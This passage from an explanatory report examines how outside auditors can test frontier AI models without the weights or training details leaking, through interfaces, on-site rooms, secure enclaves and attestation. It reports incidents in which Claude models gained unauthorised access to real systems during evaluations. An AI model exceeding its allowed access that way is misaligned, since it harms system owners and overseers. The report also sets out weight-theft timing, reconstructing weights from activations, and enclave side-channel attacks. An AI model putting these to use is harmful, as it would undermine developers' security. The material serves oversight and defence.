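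A developer can also expose its own secrets. *Fortune* learned of Mythos after a security lapse left details of it in a publicly accessible database, according to Quiroz-Gutierrez. A company that refused every auditor would still face all these risks, so the relevant measure is how much risk auditors would add. A handful of auditors working on a developer's premises might add very little compared with the risk from its own staff. They would add more if each brought subcontractors, since the Mythos group seems to have needed only one contractor's account.

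### The record of safety auditors

None of these cases is known to involve an independent safety auditor who leaked weights or training details. This is weak evidence that auditors can keep such secrets, because they have been given so few. Charnock and colleagues noted that no auditor had tried full white-box access on a proprietary model by January 2026. A clean record with black-box access is almost no guide to what would happen if dozens of auditors could copy weights.

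LLaMA is the nearest precedent for giving auditors access to a model. Meta gave the weights to outside researchers, partly for safety work, and the weights leaked publicly. But the controls were loose, so this one case cannot show how often a stricter arrangement would fail. It is better evidence against sending out copies of a model than against letting outsiders examine it without giving them a copy.

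Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes another kind of failure in outside evaluation. In three incidents, Claude models gained unauthorised access to real computer systems. Anthropic had deliberately run the models without their cyber safeguards for testing, and they reached the internet because of a misconfiguration in a third party's evaluation environment. The company blamed its operational security as well as the models' behaviour, and planned an independent review with METR.

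Anthropic scanned about 481 million transcripts and identified four cybersecurity evaluations in which its models had reached the open internet. The same outside partner had built all four, according to Stan (2026), in *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models*. These incidents involved models acting on other people's systems, not theft of the models, but a similar mistake on a machine that held the weights could give a thief a way to reach them. A developer that sent weights to an evaluator would be relying on the evaluator's network settings as well as its honesty.

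## Letting auditors examine a model without taking it away

A developer that keeps the weights on its own machines does not have to rely on an evaluator's network settings to protect them. But the auditor then has to send tests to the model, and the developer has to release the results without leaking the model. How hard this is depends on whether the secret is the weights or the training details.

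Stolen weights are usually more useful to a thief than stolen source code. Someone who stole a voting machine's code would still have had to find a flaw, build an attack and reach a machine, and the vendor might have fixed the flaw by then. Stolen weights work as soon as the thief loads them onto suitable hardware, and the developer can't patch or recall the copy. But weights are harder to move because they are much larger. At 40 characters a line, Sequoia's 800,000 lines of voting-machine code would take up about 32 megabytes. A model with a trillion weights takes up about 30,000 times as much space, even at one byte per weight.

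Unlike a model, training details can't be run, but the most valuable ones, such as which mix of data worked best, may fit on one page or in a reviewer's memory.

### How long it takes to copy a model

A trillion weights at one byte each take up one terabyte, or 1,000 gigabytes. If the machine that holds them can send out only one gigabyte a day, a thief would need 1,000 days to copy them over the network, compared with ten days at 100 gigabytes a day.

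A thief can shorten this by compressing the weights first, usually by rounding each one to a coarser value that takes fewer bits. A model rounded to four bits per weight often works nearly as well as the original, though rounding to two bits tends to do more damage.

| Bits per weight | Size of the copy | Time at 1 gigabyte a day | Time at 100 gigabytes a day |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 1,000 gigabytes | 1,000 days | 10 days |
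| 4 | 500 gigabytes | 500 days | 5 days |
| 2 | 250 gigabytes | 250 days | 2.5 days |

At the lower limit, even the smallest copy would take more than eight months to steal, which gives the developer a long time to notice. Newer models would probably have overtaken the stolen one by then, although a model that could help someone make a weapon would still be dangerous.

A daily limit on data leaving the system works only if it covers every way out. At a gigabyte a day per account, copying a one-terabyte model would take 1,000 days with one account but only 100 with ten, and someone in the building could copy the whole model onto a portable drive. Brundage and colleagues give the removal of weights on a USB stick as an example of an act that is hard to detect but has big consequences.

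A developer also couldn't put such a limit on its public service, because a billion replies a day at one kilobyte each come to a terabyte, the size of the model. The auditors would therefore need a separate machine with its own connection.

The limit does not protect training details. One gigabyte holds more than 300,000 pages at about 3,000 characters a page, and a reviewer who remembers a page can disclose it without using a network.

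The limit does hinder honest auditors, because activations take up a lot of storage. Suppose a model has 100 layers, and each outputs 16,000 two-byte numbers for every piece of text it processes, typically a short word or part of a longer one. That is 3.2 megabytes per piece, so one gigabyte would hold the activations for about 310 pieces, less than a page of text. An auditor studying activations in bulk therefore has to analyse them where the model is kept and take away only the results.

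### Running tests through an interface

A structured interface lets an auditor do this from a distance. It is software that accepts the auditor's tests and runs them on the developer's servers. A test that uses activations could work like this:

1. The developer gives the auditor a mock model, which accepts the same commands as the real one but has worthless weights.
2. The auditor writes the test and debugs it on the mock model.
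3. The auditor submits the test, and the interface checks that it uses only permitted operations.
4. The server runs the test on the real model. It might, for example, train a lie detector on the activations.
5. The auditor receives the detector's score, but not the activations or the weights.

This protects the weights well if the results are small. Raw activations are riskier because an auditor could use them to work out the weights. In simplified form, a layer multiplies its input x by a grid of weights W to produce its output y, so y = Wx. An auditor who gathered enough different inputs into a table X, and the matching outputs into a table Y, could calculate W = YX⁻¹. For a layer that takes in 16,000 numbers, 16,000 suitable inputs would be enough. The two tables would take up at least as much space as the layer's weights, so a limit on outgoing data would slow this attack too.

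Charnock and colleagues suggest safeguards that other industries already use, such as accounts that expire automatically, access to only the material a person's role requires, and a log of every file opened and operation performed. They warn that these safeguards take staff time, and that a developer may have nobody who has set them up before.

The auditor loses the freedom to explore. A mock model has none of the real one's odd behaviour, so the auditor can't notice something strange while writing the test and change course. Any test that the interface's designers did not foresee needs the developer's permission. Brundage and colleagues want independent mediators to settle disputes over access quickly. Without them, a developer could win a dispute just by waiting for the audit to end.

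### Working on the developer's premises

An auditor in the developer's building can follow up a strange result straight away. Under the measures Charnock and colleagues list, the developer would screen the auditor, provide an escort, keep sensitive documents in a review room and ban wireless connections on outside devices. The inspection rooms in the lawsuits against OpenAI follow a similar pattern.

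Brundage and colleagues also suggest lending auditors monitored company laptops. Auditors would travel less, but an auditor working at home could photograph the screen or leave the laptop where someone else could do so.

On-site work is better than an interface for examining training details, because the developer can control who reads a document, though not what they remember. But auditors working on-site depend on the developer's tools and computing power, and they would find it hard to keep their test questions private or to discuss a finding without the developer hearing.

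Dividing access within the audit team reduces the number of people who could remember a given secret. Brundage and colleagues propose showing some material to only part of the team, on site and under a strict confidentiality agreement, or dividing it among different auditors. For instance, two people might read the full training method and answer questions from colleagues who test the model. A tester could ask whether the developer had ever rewarded the model for hiding its reasoning, and get a yes or no without learning how the training worked.

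This also limits what the audit can find. The two readers may not know which detail would explain a strange test result, and the testers may not know what to ask. If several organisations share the work, each may assume another has checked something, as Ciber and Wyle did with voting machines. Brundage and colleagues would make one lead auditor responsible for the whole audit, but that person would need to see enough of the secret material to notice such a gap.

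They also suggest using AI to summarise or paraphrase documents to remove sensitive details, but this could also remove an important warning. The auditor could check for this by planting known problems in sample documents and seeing whether they appear in the summaries.

### How a secure enclave works

With an interface or a locked room, the developer can usually see the auditor's tests. A secure enclave is meant to protect both sides, by running the computation on a chip that hides its contents even from whoever operates the machine. *Double Blind Evals* explains how this works:

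1. The chip's manufacturer builds secret numbers into each chip. The chip uses them to sign messages, and the manufacturer publishes certificates that let anyone check the signatures.
2. When the enclave starts, the chip creates a new key and encrypts everything in the enclave's memory. It destroys the key when the enclave stops.
3. As each layer of software loads, the system records its hash. The chip signs these hashes in an attestation report.
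4. The developer and the auditor each compare the hashes with the ones they expect. They can work these out by building the software themselves from public source code. Each also supplies a random number for the report to include, so that nobody can pass off an old report as new.
5. If everything matches, the developer sends in the weights and the auditor sends in the test questions, both encrypted.
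6. The enclave runs only code that both sides have approved, releases the agreed result and shuts down.

A developer may want to keep the code that runs its model secret, but the auditor needs to know that this code won't copy the questions and send them out. *Double Blind Evals* proposes letting each side black out parts of its code, provided that the hidden parts call only functions from an approved list, none of which can send data out of the enclave.

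An auditor has even less flexibility with an enclave than with an interface, because the developer has to approve every change to the test code. Enclaves are therefore better for running a fixed set of questions than for an investigation in which the auditor chooses each question based on earlier answers.

### From GPT-2 to Gemini

OpenMined, a nonprofit that develops privacy software, tested this approach in 2024 with Anthropic and AISI. Trask, Yesilyurt and colleagues report in *Secure Enclaves for AI Evaluation* that they used an Nvidia H100, a chip for running AI models, in Microsoft's cloud. They used GPT-2, an old public OpenAI model with at most 1.5 billion weights, in place of an Anthropic model, and five rows from a public set of biology questions in place of AISI's secret tests.

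The process took 28 minutes and 3 seconds, with everyone on the same call. Moving the files, running the test and returning the results took 1 minute and 11 seconds, and the participants spent the rest of the time agreeing on what to run. That is not long for one test, but at that rate an auditor who wanted to change the code 50 times would spend about 22 hours on approvals.

The pilot showed that two organisations could complete the procedure, but neither had a secret at risk. The researchers could also see GPT-2's whole architecture, which a developer would normally want to hide. Trask and colleagues warned that larger models would create another way for information to leak, because these models need many chips and the timing of messages between the chips could reveal something about the model.

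A larger trial followed in 2026. On 27 August, Isaac, Messing and Lum (2026) announced in *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations* that outside evaluators had tested Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite in an enclave without seeing its weights, and that Google could not see the evaluators' questions. OpenMined's *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model* describes this as the milestone the 2024 pilot had not reached, because both sides now had real secrets to protect.

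The AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI) used one set of questions, which MLCommons, a group that runs AI benchmarks, had never shown to any model. These questions covered weapons, cyberattacks, hate speech, self-harm and violent crime. AVERI decrypted the answers, and its own staff graded them. Singapore's AI safety institute used the other set, which was private and designed to draw out content that would be harmful in Singapore.

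*Double Blind Evals*, written by staff from all the participating organisations, acknowledges gaps in what outsiders could check. Rewriting Gemini to use only public software would have taken too much work, so AVERI agreed to proceed without being able to inspect all the code. Outsiders also could not reproduce the enclave's operating system exactly, because each build includes a private signing key.

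Google's role was perhaps a more serious weakness. An enclave's protection normally depends on the cloud company and the chip manufacturer not working together against the user. Here Google owned the model, ran the cloud, and provided the services that signed and verified the attestation report, so an evaluator that wanted protection from Google had to rely partly on Google to provide it. A cloud company with no stake in the model would be a better host, if the developer were willing to send its encrypted weights there.

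The trial is good evidence that a developer will put a commercial model in an enclave, but weaker evidence that the method is ready for the largest models. Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite is a small model from 2025, and the test ran on one H100 GPU with 80 gigabytes of memory, less than a tenth of the memory needed for a model with a trillion one-byte weights. NIST, the US standards agency, is also working with OpenMined on secure evaluations and plans to use the results in voluntary standards.

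### White-box tests inside an enclave

The Gemini trial protected the questions but gave evaluators only the model's answers. Tlaie and Farrell (2025), in *Securing External Deeper-than-black-box GPAI Evaluations*, argued that evaluators need to examine a model's internals to uncover hidden risks. Pour Demain, the Brussels think tank where Farrell worked, has since tested whether evaluators can examine those internals in an enclave.

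McCann-Sayles and Verma (2026) describe the test in *Auditing a frontier model without seeing its weights*. They work for Tinfoil, which supplied the enclave and sells such services. The test used GLM-5.1, a model with about 744 billion weights, running on eight Nvidia H200 chips. Pour Demain's design lets an auditor record and alter activations, calculate gradients and see which parts of the model handle a given input, while the system monitors and restricts what leaves it. This covers much of white-box access, though fine-tuning is not on the list.

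Encryption made the white-box tests 33 to 38 per cent slower and ordinary use 5 to 7 per cent slower. Normally the main processor records the instructions for producing text once, and the AI chips replay the recording for each piece. The tool that copies activations cannot work during a replay, so the processor has to send the instructions one at a time. The enclave encrypts this traffic, and each exchange adds a delay.

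The tool added far more time than the encryption did. In one set of timings, a run with neither took 0.445 seconds, and a run with both took 2.168 seconds, nearly five times as long. The tool alone would have raised the time to 1.567 seconds. An auditor with enough computing time could accept this delay, since an audit processes far fewer prompts than a public service. The speed results are encouraging, but GLM-5.1's weights are public, so the test doesn't show that a developer would trust the arrangement with a secret model.

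### Is the audited model the one customers use?

Even an audit in a perfect enclave would be worthless if the developer submitted a well-behaved model and sold a different one. Comparing hashes can reveal a switch. The enclave calculates a hash of the weights during the audit, and the servers that later run the model for customers attest to the hash of the weights they have loaded. If the hashes match, the weights are almost certainly the same. The developer can publish the hash because it is only a few dozen characters long and nobody can work out the weights from it. This comparison serves the same purpose for a model as binary equivalence did for Huawei's equipment.

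A matching hash on one server does not prove that every customer's prompt goes to a server like it, because the developer could run the audited model on one server for inspectors and a different model elsewhere. Customers' software could solve this by checking the server's attestation before sending each prompt, much as a web browser checks a site's certificate.

A hash of the weights also does not detect changes to the standing instructions, safety filters or connected tools. Attestation can cover these too, if the developer includes them. According to *Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model* (2026), Microsoft's Azure cloud already offers a service that publishes the approved versions of the model, its standing instructions and the software that runs it.

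A mismatch between hashes can also be a false alarm. Developers often round a model's weights to make it cheaper to run, and the rounded copy has a different hash even if it behaves almost identically. The simplest solution is to audit the copy that customers will use and repeat at least some of the tests whenever it changes.

Even a complete attestation covers only the systems that the developer chose to attest, and it doesn't show that they are safe. It also depends on the security of the chip. Trask and colleagues note that researchers broke earlier enclaves by inducing faults or by measuring side effects of the computation, and if a manufacturer lost control of its signing keys, that would cast doubt on every report signed with them.

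If customers' servers can't produce attestations, auditors can compare a model's answers before and after release. Brundage and colleagues include these comparisons, a form of statistical signature, in their second assurance level. They caution that researchers don't yet know how small a change in the weights the signatures can detect, and have barely studied whether they can detect changes to the filters or standing instructions.

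More ambitious methods could prove facts about a model without showing it to the auditor. A zero-knowledge proof establishes mathematically that a statement is true and reveals nothing else, but Brundage and colleagues say such proofs still take too much computation for practical use at scale. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) proposes secure devices for AI chips that could show that a developer had run particular tests at regular intervals during training, which would help auditors who now see only the finished model.

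### The taskforce's matrix of access and risk

Hurel and colleagues present the taskforce's ratings of each type of access in a matrix. A rating is high if an attack would be much harder without that access, medium if the access would make the attack meaningfully easier, and low if it would help only indirectly. The matrix covers the seven risks that the taskforce identified, plus weaponisation, the use of a model's abilities to do harm.

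| What the evaluator can use | High risk | Medium risk | Low risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompts and outputs | Jailbreak | Theft, weaponisation, credential compromise, access persistence | Reconstruction, accidental exposure |
| Internals, to read | Theft, accidental exposure | Reconstruction, jailbreak, weaponisation, credential compromise | None |
| Internals, to change | Manipulation, jailbreak, weaponisation, access persistence | Theft, accidental exposure, credential compromise | None |
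| System settings | None | Jailbreak, accidental exposure, credential compromise, access persistence | Manipulation |
| Training data | Reconstruction, accidental exposure | Manipulation, weaponisation, credential compromise | Jailbreak |
| Evaluation data and results | Accidental exposure | Reconstruction, jailbreak, credential compromise | Manipulation, weaponisation |
| Connected tools | Access persistence | Jailbreak | None |
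| Computing infrastructure | Credential compromise, access persistence | Theft, manipulation, weaponisation, accidental exposure | Reconstruction, jailbreak |

The matrix puts everyone who can read a model's internals in one row, so an auditor who can download the weights gets the same high rating for theft risk as one who can only ask a server to analyse activations and return a score. The ratings describe the risk without safeguards, so a developer that used the matrix to refuse all white-box tests would be misreading it.

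The taskforce lists safeguards separately. These are some of the main ones:

| Risk | Technical control | Procedure | Contract term |
|---|---|---|---|
| Theft | Enclaves, or systems that block exports | Logging sessions and screening staff | Destruction of data afterwards |
| Reconstruction | Interfaces limited to the agreed task | Need-to-know approval and reviews of query patterns | Non-compete clauses |
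| Jailbreak | Fine-tuning in an isolated environment | Time limits on attack testing | Rules for disclosing flaws |
| Accidental exposure | Tools that detect or block data leaks | Security training | Duty to report incidents |
| Credential compromise | Multi-factor login and hardware keys | Monitoring for unusual activity | Security assessment before access |
| Access persistence | Accounts that expire automatically | Checklists for ending access | Fixed end dates |

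Most of these are ordinary security measures, and several would have helped in past cases. For example, permissions limited to the agreed task might have stopped the Discord group from reaching Claude Mythos Preview with a contractor's login. Evaluators also have to secure their own systems. On 1 October 2026, UK AISI announced that it had made security changes to its frontier evaluations and still had work to do.

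The list has no separate entry for model manipulation, one of the main dangers of letting auditors change a model's internals. One answer is to let auditors alter only a copy that no customer will use and that is deleted after the test. An auditor could then fine-tune the copy freely without risking a back door in the public version.

### When the developer runs the room

The taskforce makes the developer responsible for every technical control and for reviewing evaluators' query patterns. That is reasonable for detecting theft, but the developer can also see from the query records what the auditor is testing, and could prepare its explanations in advance. It could also influence the audit by supplying slow machines, leaving out a tool or keeping an awkward model version off the list.

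Brundage and colleagues say a secure test environment should prevent the company under audit from observing or influencing the tests. They point to the environments regulators run for testing food, medical devices and car emissions. A regulator could host a model in the same way, but a second organisation would then hold a copy of the weights, which carries the same risks as the deposit and filing methods.

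Enclaves can avoid this problem because they let the developer protect its weights without being able to read the tests. Whoever launches an enclave can still switch it off, according to *Double Blind Evals*. But a developer that can't see the questions or answers would struggle to tell which test to interrupt. The auditor could also launch the enclave itself, or report every interruption publicly.

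For on-site work, a neutral third party could hold the session logs and open them only if somebody had good reason to suspect a leak. The developer would then be unable to spot a theft as it happened, so an automatic limit on outgoing data would have to stay in place.

Keeping the tests secret from the developer does not help if the developer hides a model. To detect omissions, Brundage and colleagues suggest randomly sampling internal logs, comparing public documents with private ones, and accounting for the company's computing power to see whether it could have trained a model it didn't declare. They also want protected channels and rewards for whistleblowers. An employee could quickly reveal an undeclared model that months of white-box testing on other models would miss.

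They also suggest embedding auditors in the company for long periods, with at least as much access to information as ordinary employees. American regulators do this at the largest banks and at nuclear power plants. A developer can prepare for a three-day visit much more easily than for an auditor who is there every week and can join a meeting unannounced. But auditors who spend years among the same colleagues may grow reluctant to criticise them, so a regulator would need to rotate the auditors, and each replacement would be one more person who knew the company's secrets.
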